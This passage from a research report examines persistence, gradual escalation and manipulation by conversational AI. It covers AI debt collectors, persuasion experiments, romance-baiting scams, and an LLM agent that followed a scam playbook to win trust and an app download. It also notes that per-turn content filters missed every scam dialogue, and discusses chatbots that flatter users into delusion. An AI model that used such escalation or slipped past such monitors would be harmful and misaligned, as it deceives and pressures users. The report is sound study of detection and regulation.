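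Borrowers' promises differed more. After the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human. Those who promised the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human. The researchers suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong. If so, a machine that never tires may still not cause the social discomfort that makes human persistence effective.

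Borrowers who started with four days of AI calls were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and still 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Weekend calls and calls from inexperienced staff also recovered less money at first, but those shortfalls mostly disappeared within days. This suggests that borrowers reacted to the AI itself and not just to an ineffective first call.

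Today's language models would hold a much better conversation than this system did between 2021 and 2023, but they may not be better collectors, because they can give way too easily. A collector that never tires would still be of little use to a lender if it accepted the borrower's first excuse. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models tended to concede more than human negotiators did.

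### Long conversations and lasting effects

Research on political persuasion offers better evidence on what people gain from a longer conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

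Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a single conversation could have a lasting effect even if the model never raised the subject again.

Much of the advantage seems to come from information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across rhetorical strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions tested.

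A longer conversation leaves room for more claims, so it could be more persuasive even if nobody felt any pressure. The researchers also didn't assign people to shorter or longer conversations, so those who stayed longer may have been more interested or more open to persuasion from the start. The comparison with a written message doesn't isolate length either, because a conversation also lets the model answer objections.

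The same approach could work less well over many conversations. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent of the time when given other instructions. People who use a model every day have more chances to find out that it was wrong than people who talk to it once, and the experiments with feedback suggest that finding out would make them trust it less.

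Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people will hold long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a paid survey. An AI's ability to keep going indefinitely makes no difference once the user has left the conversation.

### Separating tirelessness from other advantages

Researchers could mistake the effects of an AI's fluency, the amount of information it supplies or the ease with which it makes each attempt for the effect of not tiring. The evidence is strongest for information, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned instructions that changed how much of it the models used. GPT-5's advantage over human advisers may have a similar source, since it sent messages about as often as they did but wrote roughly four times as much in each.

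The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded 42 per cent of people on questions they had confidently got right, while simply stating the supposed answer persuaded 17 per cent. The conversations contained arguments as well as fluent prose, so either could explain the difference. The debt-collection system shows that persistence without fluency or flexibility isn't enough to match human callers.

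A low cost per attempt makes more attempts worthwhile, but it doesn't make each one more persuasive or guarantee a profit. Even after counting human callers' salaries, Choi and colleagues found the AI less cost-effective than people, except on small debts, where it matched them. Their calculation left out the costs of recruiting and managing staff and of developing the AI.

Tirelessness isn't needed to explain why language models outperform people in these experiments. It may still matter when a fluent model keeps asking someone who keeps refusing, which none of the experiments tested.

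An experiment could isolate the effect of never tiring by using the same model throughout and changing only when it stops asking. Participants would use an assistant for real tasks over two weeks, with a small budget that they could spend or keep. The assistant would offer a paid extra, and the researchers would randomly split those who declined into three groups. In the first group, the assistant would never mention the offer again. In the second, it would stop after as many attempts as human salespeople typically make, which the researchers would measure beforehand. In the third, it would keep asking until the two weeks ended. The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of continuing after a person would have given up.

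In each of the last two groups, half the people would receive the same short offer every time, and the other half would receive a new argument with each offer. Some people in the first group would receive those arguments without being asked to buy anything. The researchers could then tell whether people responded to the new information or to the repeated requests. The assistant's other replies would need to be equally long and helpful in every group.

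The researchers would also have to count everyone who joined a group, including those who stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, the most persistent version could look successful only because the people it annoyed had left. If 10 per cent of the second group and 15 per cent of the third bought the extra, the study would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

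Even a clear rise in purchases wouldn't show that repeated asking had worn people down, since a later offer might have reached them at a better moment. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could let buyers cancel for a full refund a few days later, on a web page where the assistant couldn't respond. People who wanted the extra would mostly keep it, while those who bought it only to stop the requests could easily cancel.

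## How does gradual escalation work when each message looks harmless?

Gradual escalation often begins with a request the person accepts, unlike repeated asking, which begins with a refusal. Each new request goes slightly beyond what the person has already accepted, so they may never refuse anything. A count of repeated requests after a refusal would then be zero, even if the person ends up agreeing to something they would have rejected at the start.

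Escalation can continue after the target refuses. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, study romance-baiting, in which scammers build a close relationship with someone online and then steer them into a fake investment. One victim told them about a man who kept offering to help with investments. When the victim refused and said it was risky, the man praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and asked for help managing his own account instead. Then he began to describe their future together in the same city. An annotator reading one message at a time would see a compliment, an apology, a request for a favour and a romantic daydream.

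### How small steps add up

The first request is easy to agree to because helping with somebody else's account doesn't appear to put the victim's own savings at risk.

Someone who agrees to help once may then start to see themselves as a helpful person, or may feel that stopping would be inconsistent. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) reviews six processes that can affect whether people agree to further requests, and argues that several can operate at the same time. One of them, reactance, would make people less likely to agree.

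Each agreement can also shift what seems normal, because people may compare a new request with the last one and not with where they started. Suppose a person accepts any request that exceeds what they are used to by no more than $d$. After each agreement, their sense of what is normal moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new request. If they start at zero, the largest request they will accept at step $n$ is

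$$r_n = d\,[1 + \alpha(n-1)]$$

The earlier example scored a cooking chatbot's requests from 1 (saving a recipe) to 4 (paying for a year). With $d$ = 1, a user would refuse the year's subscription if the chatbot opened with it. She would accept it at the fourth step if her sense of what is normal adjusted fully each time ($\alpha$ = 1), and at the seventh if it adjusted halfway ($\alpha$ = 0.5). If it never adjusted ($\alpha$ = 0), she would refuse everything above 1, however slowly the chatbot escalated. This is only an illustration, since people also refuse requests for reasons other than the size of the step. But it shows why an annotator who compares each message only with the previous one can miss the escalation, just as the user can.

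The user also has more to lose by backing out as time goes on. By the time the chatbot asks her to buy a year's subscription, she may have saved 200 recipes that she would lose by leaving. Paying to keep them may be sensible even if she has no wish to be consistent. Romance-baiting scammers create this kind of loss on purpose. When victims try to withdraw their money, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account, so that victims who give up lose everything they have paid in.

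### Evidence from the foot-in-the-door technique

Most experiments on escalation have only two steps. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later, they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in the house listing the products there. About 53 per cent agreed, compared with 22 per cent of women who heard only the second request.

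Later research found a smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments), put the correlation between receiving the small request first and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean 58.5 per cent of those who had received the small request first agreed, compared with 41.5 per cent of the others. The technique worked only for prosocial topics, such as giving to charity. The time between the requests made no difference, so a persuader might be able to make the large request in a later session.

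*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis, covers 37 results on prosocial requests. It found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), or roughly 60 against 40 per cent on the same scale as before. The effect varied considerably between studies. Given the paper's estimate of that variation, it would be absent or reversed in about one setting in ten. The studies were small, with a median of 74 participants.

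Direct replication has gone less well. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. The effect is probably real for charitable requests, but it is modest and unreliable. The scammer who wanted help with his account was asking for a favour, which is closer to a charitable request than selling subscriptions is, so the evidence may not apply at all to a chatbot that sells them.

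The usual explanations have weaker support than the effect itself. If seeing themselves as helpful were enough to make people more helpful, recalling a good deed or writing about their good qualities should also work, but Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable effect of that kind. Dolinski (2009) points out that people receive several requests a day and turn some down, so it is unclear why one small favour should change how they see themselves. The wish to be consistent is often linked to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss their failure to replicate one major type of dissonance experiment, though they don't claim to have disproved the theory.

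There is also little evidence that one bad act leads to the next. Ferguson and colleagues analysed 132 results from experiments where people first did, recalled or imagined something wrong, and found no reliable tendency to do wrong afterwards. Some people compensated by behaving better. But the meta-analyses included only behaviour measured in the same session, so they can't rule out behaviour gradually getting worse over weeks or months.

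### How scammers divide the work

Romance-baiting takes many more steps. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 industry insiders, the insiders mainly about scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

The scams have three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the first, workers contact many people, often with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They find out about each person's job, family and investing experience, and drop those with little money or too many doubts. In the second, they build trust for weeks or months through daily messages, invented life stories and occasional remarks about successful investments. In the third, the victim puts money into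 a fake trading platform. Early on, the scammers often let the victim withdraw some real money, then press for larger deposits.

In one operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages. Once a victim trusts them, these workers hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money. A worker may therefore spend weeks building a friendship and never ask for money. Someone who read only that worker's messages would see the friendship but not the reason for it. If a language model did the worker's job, its provider would see no more than that.

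That replacement had begun but was far from complete. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody reported a scam that a language model ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper.

### A week with a human and a language model

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could handle the trust-building stage. Participants spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

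The agent followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks. It talked about food, hobbies and childhood memories in the first days, and pretended to be ill on the fourth day. On the fifth, it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the seventh, it asked the participant to download and review that app, which was harmless. The human partners, who had six hours of training, followed a similar agenda and recommended a puzzle app.

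The language model persuaded 46 per cent of participants to try its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners. Participants also gave the model higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007), emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The model also scored higher on reliability and trust in an online setting, but those differences could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076 and 0.085).

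With 22 participants, the percentages correspond to ten people who agreed to the model's request and four who agreed to the human's. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the model's, a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives p = 0.07.

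More importantly, the experiment can't show that gradual escalation works. Both partners built up to their request over a week, so the gap between them must come from something else. The model may have been warmer or more responsive, and participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. The apps and the reasons for recommending them also differed. To measure the effect of the build-up, the researchers would have needed another group that received the request on the first day. The experiment also didn't test persistence, because each partner was assigned only one request, at the end.

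Trying a free app is also much less risky than handing over savings. The participants had joined a university study, and their partners had said they were part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think the app was safe. But real scammers have far more practice than the human partners had, and they have much more than a week to work on someone.

### What the content filters read

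The same paper reports that standard content filters detected 0.0 per cent of romance-baiting conversations. The researchers tested the filters on 250 dialogues written by GPT-4.1, because they did not think it ethical to send real conversations from the experiment to outside companies. Each dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues included only the first two stages, so they stopped before the attempt to take money.

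The filters read one turn at a time. If they flagged any turn, the researchers counted the whole dialogue as flagged.

| Filter | Romance-baiting flagged | Of these, flagged correctly | Tax scams flagged | E-commerce scams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | None | 97.6% | 75.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 18.8% | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Google Perspective | 1.6% | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |

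The 0.0 per cent figure therefore means the filters never flagged a dialogue for the right reason. OpenAI's filter, for example, misclassified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

The filters had other problems besides reading single turns. OpenAI's and Google's look mainly for abusive language, so they missed even the tax scams, which are full of threats and false urgency. Llama Guard 3 caught most of the tax scams but had no category that fitted a friendly stranger. The dialogues may also have contained too little evidence for anyone to find. A lonely person's new friend might send many of the same messages, and the test did not include a reader who saw the whole dialogue.

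### Does reading the whole conversation help?

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) made that comparison in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. They tested detectors on 128 scams of eight kinds, mixed with 150 innocent conversations. They also used 83 real romance-fraud conversations with a median length of 469 messages. Unlike the dialogues in the filter test, these included the attempt to get money.

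| What the detector read | Scams found in the mixed set | Scams found in the long romance set |
|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 48.2% |
| The whole transcript | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| A running summary and recent messages | 98.4% | 100% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of context, because the single-message detector was designed to look for signs of phishing, such as suspicious links and phone numbers. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because both show results from the same language model, which found far more scams when it could read all the messages.

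The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the long romance set contained no innocent conversations and a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. The median alarm also came at the sixth turn, before almost any of the escalation had happened. The detector may therefore have recognised a typical opening, such as a message from a supposed army officer, rather than a gradual build-up.

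The system with the running summary wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the innocent conversations in the mixed set. Adnan and colleagues then wrote 76 harmless conversations that resembled the start of a scam, and the system wrongly flagged five of them (6.6 per cent). Two of those five were among the ten conversations in which a wrong number led to a friendly chat. From the text alone, a new friendship can look much like the trust-building stage of a scam.

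Recognising a scam is also easier than tracking how far it has progressed. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to reconstruct 11,573 scam conversations from victims' reports to the US Better Business Bureau. They divided each conversation into first contact, engagement and the final attempt to get money or information. They then asked models to judge at each turn whether the final stage was about to begin.

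Four language models given only a prompt scored between 63 and 70 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A simple formula that used only the number of rounds so far scored 77.6, and the best model the researchers trained for the task scored 83.4. Every conversation was a scam, which makes the number of rounds unusually informative, and newer language models may do better. Still, anyone who uses an LLM judge to track rising pressure should check that it outperforms a formula based only on the number of rounds.

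Stage models can be more detailed than this. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses seven stages, starting with the victim's wish for an ideal partner and ending with another scam against the same person. The first stage may begin before anyone sends a message, so an annotator can't expect to find it in the text.

### Grooming and the cost of false alarms

Researchers who study the online grooming of children faced these problems much earlier. An adult who wants to abuse a child often begins by asking about school, family or hobbies, as a friend of the same age might. Researchers therefore used stage models, which treat early messages as part of a longer process, and labelled whole conversations by their outcome. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) applied such stages to chat logs, partly to try to reduce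 false alarms.

Grooming can be detected accurately after a conversation has ended, but protecting a child requires detecting it sooner. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) describes a system from a 2012 competition that first picked out suspicious conversations and then identified the offender in each. Its F-score, which combines the share of offenders found with the share of accusations that were right, was 87.3 per cent.

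In *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect predators earlier. They used a three-stage model in which the offender exchanges personal information, then introduces sexual topics, then tries to arrange a meeting. They counted only turns from the last two stages as risky, because people exchange personal information in ordinary chats too.

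The test set had 69 grooming conversations and 11,733 ordinary ones. The table gives results for four detectors, with false-alarm counts calculated from the published shares.

| How the detector learned | Grooming conversations found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation label copied to every turn | 69 | About 7,000 | 1% |
| Whole-conversation labels on longer segments | 69 | About 250 | 21.5% |
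| A separate label for each turn | 69 | About 40 | 63.3% |
| The same, with extra training on when to raise the alarm | 68 | About 56 | 54.8% |

Whole-conversation labels record that an innocent opening led to abuse, but a detector trained on them may learn to flag innocent openings. Labeling single turns corrected this, and the detectors that used those labels could still take up to 50 earlier messages as input.

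The second row also shows that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when grooming is rare. The detector wrongly flagged only about 2 per cent of ordinary conversations, yet it produced more than three false alarms for every real case. On a service where grooming is rarer still, the ratio would be worse, and each false alarm could mean suspecting an innocent person of trying to abuse a child.

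An and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which an alarm counted as correct only if it came on a risky turn. The share of correct alarms fell to 4.7 per cent for the detector in the second row and 47.5 per cent for the one in the last row. The older detector raised most of its alarms on harmless remarks or exchanges of personal information. Such an alarm could still protect a child, but it is hard to tell whether the detector picked up an early sign of risk or was right by chance.

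Longer conversations also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The ordinary conversations averaged 36 turns and the grooming conversations 2,050. A real friendship of 2,050 turns contains about 57 stretches of 36. If the best-timed detector kept its false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent on each stretch, and the stretches were independent, it would have roughly a one-in-four chance of wrongly flagging the friendship at some point. A manipulation detector that monitored someone's companion chatbot for months would have the same problem.

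The stages don't always come in the same order. An and colleagues note that offenders adapt to the child's responses, and that 77 training conversations are too few to cover all the variations. Their labels don't record those responses, which might show whether the pressure was working. In many datasets in this field, the "child" is also an adult posing as one, who may respond differently from a real child.

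### Planned escalation and drift

The language model in the seven-day experiment followed a plan, but a conversation can also escalate through drift, where each turn adapts to the one before and no one intends the end point.

Suppose a user describes her theory and the chatbot calls it interesting. Encouraged, she says it could be important, and the chatbot agrees and suggests how it might change the field. A hundred messages later, both are writing as if she had made a historic discovery. If each exchange made the claim 5 per cent stronger, it would be more than 11 times as strong after 50 exchanges. This drift is one reason to study chat logs of delusional conversations, which a later section covers.

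A company's training choices can make escalation more likely even if nobody chooses where a particular conversation ends. For example, a company that rewards its model for long conversations may end up with one that encourages whatever the user seems excited about.

Scores for single turns can't distinguish planned escalation from drift, because both can produce the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The order of strategies that *CogManip* found can't distinguish them either, since a model could move from arguments to emotional pressure in response to what the user said.

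The best evidence of a plan is a record of one, such as a scam playbook, an operator's instruction or a goal in the model's private reasoning. Another sign is a message that serves little purpose except to set up a later request, like the remark about the app on the fifth day. There may be a plan even without such evidence, because an investigator may not have all the records and a model's goal may not appear in its written reasoning.

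Researchers could also compare where conversations end up, rather than the steps they take, since a skilled scammer may approach each victim differently. A chatbot with a sales target should lead users with very different interests to the same purchase, while drift should take them in different directions. Similar outcomes don't prove planning, though, because a chatbot that flatters everyone could convince many users that they are geniuses without planning to.

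An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could copy a conversation halfway through the escalation and change the user's next message so that she loses interest and asks about something else. They would continue the conversation many times from that point. A chatbot that is following a plan should return to the request, perhaps in a different way. If it does, the researchers could delete the operator's instruction and run the copies again to test whether it was the cause. If the chatbot drops the subject as soon as the user does, drift is the more likely explanation.

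## When is persistence legitimate, and when is it undue pressure?

Repetition alone doesn't make a request undue pressure. A medication app may send the same message every morning for years because the user asked it to, yet it would score worse than the dinner-planning chatbot on a measure that only counts repeats. Five hard cases show what else matters.

| Case | Did the user ask for it? | Has the user refused? | What do later messages add? | Who mainly benefits? | Can the user stop it and keep the service? |
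|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app reminds a patient to take her tablets | Yes | No | Nothing new | The patient | Yes |
| A running coach stays strict, as the user requested | Yes | "Not today" | Sometimes a new plan | The user | Only if it accepts "stop coaching me" |
| A tutor explains a point again | Yes, by asking for help | No, the student hasn't understood | A new explanation | The student | Yes |
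| A chatbot urges someone in crisis to seek help | Usually not | Often | Perhaps another source of help | The user | Depends on the design |
| A sales chatbot makes a sixth offer | No | Five times | A better offer or a new argument | Mostly the operator | Often not |

Consent makes the reminder and the strict coach acceptable, but it has limits. The American debt-collection rule treats consent as narrow and temporary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), calls made with a person's prior consent are exempt from the weekly limit for up to seven days. The CFPB's commentary gives the example of a consumer who tells a collector to "call back on Monday". Her consent ends early if she withdraws it or once she and the collector have discussed the debt. By the same logic, a user who asks for a strict running coach hasn't agreed to hear about running shoes.

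The coaching chatbot is a harder case because the user's own requests conflict. On Sunday she tells it not to accept excuses, and on Wednesday she says she is too tired to run. A coach that gave up at the first excuse would be useless to her. But if she says "stop coaching me", she is withdrawing her permission to be pushed, and the coach should stop. Developers could make the difference clearer by asking users at the start which words should end the coaching.

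Refusals also vary in strength. Silence is not a refusal, "not now" only postpones the question, and "no" rejects one offer without necessarily ruling out a different one. "Stop asking" rejects the requests themselves. If a person tells a debt collector to "stop calling", the collector must not phone again, even if it has called only once. If a person opts out of electronic messages, the collector may send one more, but only to confirm the request. A chatbot could similarly reply that it won't mention the paid plan again.

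A refusal doesn't have to be permanent, since a user who declined in March might want to know in December that the price has halved. But a language model can always produce another argument, so a new argument alone is a weak reason to ask again. The CFPB's commentary suggests a better test, which is whether the urgency comes from events that the caller doesn't control. An extra call may be justified if it warns a consumer that the original lender will charge a late fee the next day, but not if it offers a "one-time only" discount that the collector could have offered all month. The free week in the dinner example is more like the discount, because the operator could have offered it at the beginning.

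Who benefits also matters, but almost any seller can claim to be helping the customer. It helps to ask who would be worse off if the requests stopped. A patient might miss her tablets without reminders, whereas ending sales offers would mainly cost the chatbot's operator money.

Some kinds of pressure are objectionable even when the user clearly benefits. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Noggle finds it plausible that the friend acts rightly overall, but that helping her without manipulation would have been better.

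When someone in crisis turns down a suggestion to get help, the danger they are in is a strong reason for a chatbot to raise the subject again, and they may be refusing a phone call rather than help of any kind. But repeating the same helpline number in every reply might drive them away or teach them to hide how they feel. The chatbot would do better to ask what puts them off, suggest contacting a friend or another service, and keep talking to them whatever they answer. It shouldn't use guilt or make further conversation conditional on their agreeing to get help.

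Being able to leave makes persistence less harmful, but doesn't excuse it. The woman planning dinners could avoid the offers only by giving up the recipes. In the Federal Register (2020), the CFPB confirmed that its general ban on harassment protects consumers even if they never use their right to opt out.

No single feature determines whether persistence is legitimate in all five cases. A clear request to stop should usually outweigh the other features, because the system can follow it without judging what is good for the user. Serious danger is the main exception.

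### Is open nagging a form of manipulation?

This report's working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, but philosophers have proposed others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists continual nagging among ten tactics that people could reasonably call manipulation. It sorts most theories into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as pressure, as trickery or as bypassing reason. Only the pressure account easily explains why nagging would count as manipulation.

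If manipulation is a form of pressure, it lies between rational persuasion, which applies none, and coercion, which applies more than anyone could reasonably resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Refusing is awkward for the patient, but not overwhelmingly difficult. Nagging makes refusal unpleasant in a similar way, because the person will have to hear the request again. On this view, wearing someone down is clearly manipulation, even if every message is polite and true.

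A drawback is that almost any repeated request places some burden on the person who hears it. Joel Rudinow narrowed the account in 1978 by counting pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness they believe will leave the target unable to resist. A chatbot that singles out users who find it hard to say no would meet this condition, but one that repeats its offer to everyone might not.

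The trickery account defines manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Inventing a deadline fits this definition, but people can nag without deceiving anyone. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk grants that trickery covers many standard cases but rejects it as a general account. Michael Cholbi has suggested that wearing someone down could still fit the account if resisting depletes their self-control until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, but the evidence for such depletion is weak.

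In some accounts, manipulation bypasses reason by being hidden. These accounts exclude open nagging and the dinner-time offers. Other versions require only that the influence makes a person's reasoning worse. Massimo Renzo's version includes deliberate interference that leads people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. On his view, the woman might still have been manipulated if the paid plan suited her but she accepted it only to end the offers.

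In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and a later book, Noggle argues that pressure and trickery both work by leading people into mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. A user who thinks "I shouldn't pay for this" and pays anyway fits this description. But another user might sensibly decide that a small fee is worth a quiet evening. She has made no mistake, even though the chatbot created the nuisance she is paying to remove.

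Persistence can be wrong without being manipulative. The encyclopedia entry describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who is entitled to decide for themselves and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. Noggle considers this excessive but not manipulative. The same would apply to a chatbot that offered a new, truthful argument for its paid plan every evening.

These disagreements affect what researchers need to put in a codebook.

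| Account of manipulation | Does an open, truthful sixth offer count? | What annotators would need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes, if it makes refusing costly enough | Refusals, later requests and the cost of continuing to refuse |
| Trickery | No, unless it produces a faulty belief, emotion or intention | False claims, and guilt or fear that doesn't fit the situation |
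| Hidden influence | No | Concealed aims or methods |
| Worse reasoning, including Noggle's mistakes | Only if it distorts the decision | Why the person agreed, which a transcript rarely shows |
| Disregard for whether the influence gives people good reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if the system uses whatever gets a sale | The operator's instructions and the model's training |

Codebooks that list false promises and false urgency fit the trickery account best. If the dinner-planning chatbot scores zero on such a codebook, the score may measure trickery correctly without measuring pressure at all.

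Researchers can measure persistence without first settling the definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature that makes an influence suspect matters more than agreeing on what manipulation is. This is a good reason to record repetition after a refusal separately and leave open whether it amounts to manipulation.

### Laws against repeated acts

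The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers persistence both in a general test and in a list of banned practices. The general test, in Article 8, is whether harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and so leads or is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 8 doesn't mention persistence, but Article 9 includes a practice's "timing, location, nature or persistence" among the factors to consider.

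The list of practices that are always unfair includes visits to a consumer's home that ignore a request to leave or not to return. It also includes "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media", except where national law justifies them to enforce a contract. *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, explains that the legal analysis considers this list before the general test. Nobody needs to show that a listed practice changed a consumer's decision.

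An annotator could recognise some of the other listed practices from one message, such as telling a customer that the seller will lose their job unless the customer buys, but persistence takes more than one message. The directive doesn't say how many messages count as persistent, and it is unclear whether the ban applies when a consumer opens a chatbot herself and finds an offer in its answer. Even if it doesn't, Articles 8 and 9 could apply. Courts or regulators can also order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof of intent, so they could act even if nobody had told the chatbot to persist.

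The Digital Services Act, another EU law, addresses repeated requests less directly. Its Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users or otherwise distort their choices. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* describes how, every few days, Snapchat asks users who have turned off notifications to allow them again, and it treats this as specifically prohibited by Article 25. But the article's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* mentions repeated requests for a choice already made only as a subject on which the European Commission may issue guidelines.

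Recital 67, part of the law's explanatory introduction, does count such requests as a dark pattern. So the criticism of Snapchat may be right, but that depends on how one interprets the general ban. Article 25 would probably not help the woman planning dinners, because it covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously resemble an online platform.

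In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires a "course of conduct" on at least two occasions for harassment of one person. Two occasions are not always enough, because the conduct must still amount to harassment, and the person responsible must know, or be in a position where they ought to know, that it does.

The Act can apply to automated messages. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued over a stream of bills and threatening letters for money she didn't owe, which continued after she complained. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and allowed her claim to proceed.

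### Seven calls in seven days

In 1977, the US Congress banned debt collectors from calling people repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass", but it did not limit the number of calls. Courts then disagreed about how much persistence showed such intent. According to the Federal Register, one court thought that 11 calls in six weeks could plausibly indicate it. Another found that 19 calls in a month, most of them unanswered, were not enough without further evidence, such as abusive language.

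The evidence did not identify seven calls as the natural limit. In a CFPB survey, 22 per cent of people who heard from collectors less than once a week said this was too often, compared with 74 per cent of those who heard from them one to three times a week and nearly 90 per cent of those who heard from them more often. The CFPB noted that calls can be more frequent than a consumer would like without being illegal. Collectors wanted more calls, and one trade group cited a member that needed an average of 20 attempts to reach someone.

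The proposals and existing limits varied widely, including in what they counted. The table shows how many attempts per week each would allow one collector.

| Limit | Person with one debt | Person with five debts |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts per person, as many consumer groups proposed | 3 | 3 |
| Two contacts per debt, an existing local rule | 2 | 10 |
| Seven calls per debt, the CFPB's figure | 7 | 35 |
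| Fifteen attempts per debt, as one collector proposed | 15 | 75 |

For a person with five debts, whether a call limit applies per person or per debt matters more than whether the limit is three or seven. A limit of three calls per debt would allow 15 calls, more than twice as many as a limit of seven per person.

A number does make the rule easier to follow. A collector can program it into a dialling system, and a consumer can check it against a phone log. Annotators would also agree more easily on whether there were eight calls than on whether the calls were oppressive.

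But the eighth call isn't much worse than the seventh. One Federal Trade Commissioner argued that harassment begins sooner, because each further call is less likely to inform the consumer and more likely to cause stress, which benefits the collector. The commissioner thought that the sixth or seventh call seems to add harassment. A limit can also become a target, and one non-profit warned that some collectors might call more often than before. A collector who made seven unanswered calls every week would make 364 in a year without exceeding the limit. The AI debt collector described earlier, which called almost twice a day, would make about twice as many.

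The CFPB first proposed a strict limit on debt collectors' calls, then replaced it with presumptions that either side could rebut. Consumer groups had warned that a strict limit would protect a collector who made 49 calls a week about seven debts, even if the purpose was to harass. Some companies wanted a chance to justify an eighth call. The rule also assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions, so nobody has to establish what a collector was thinking. A codebook could make the same assumption about chatbots, whose intentions annotators can't observe.

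The limit covers only phone calls, including voicemails that arrive without a ring. State attorneys general and others predicted that collectors would rely heavily on electronic messages, and some pointed out that these cost almost nothing. The CFPB still set no numerical limit on them. It relied on the general ban on harassment and doubted that sending excessive messages would be profitable. That reasoning is less reassuring for chatbots, which can add an offer to a reply the user already wants.

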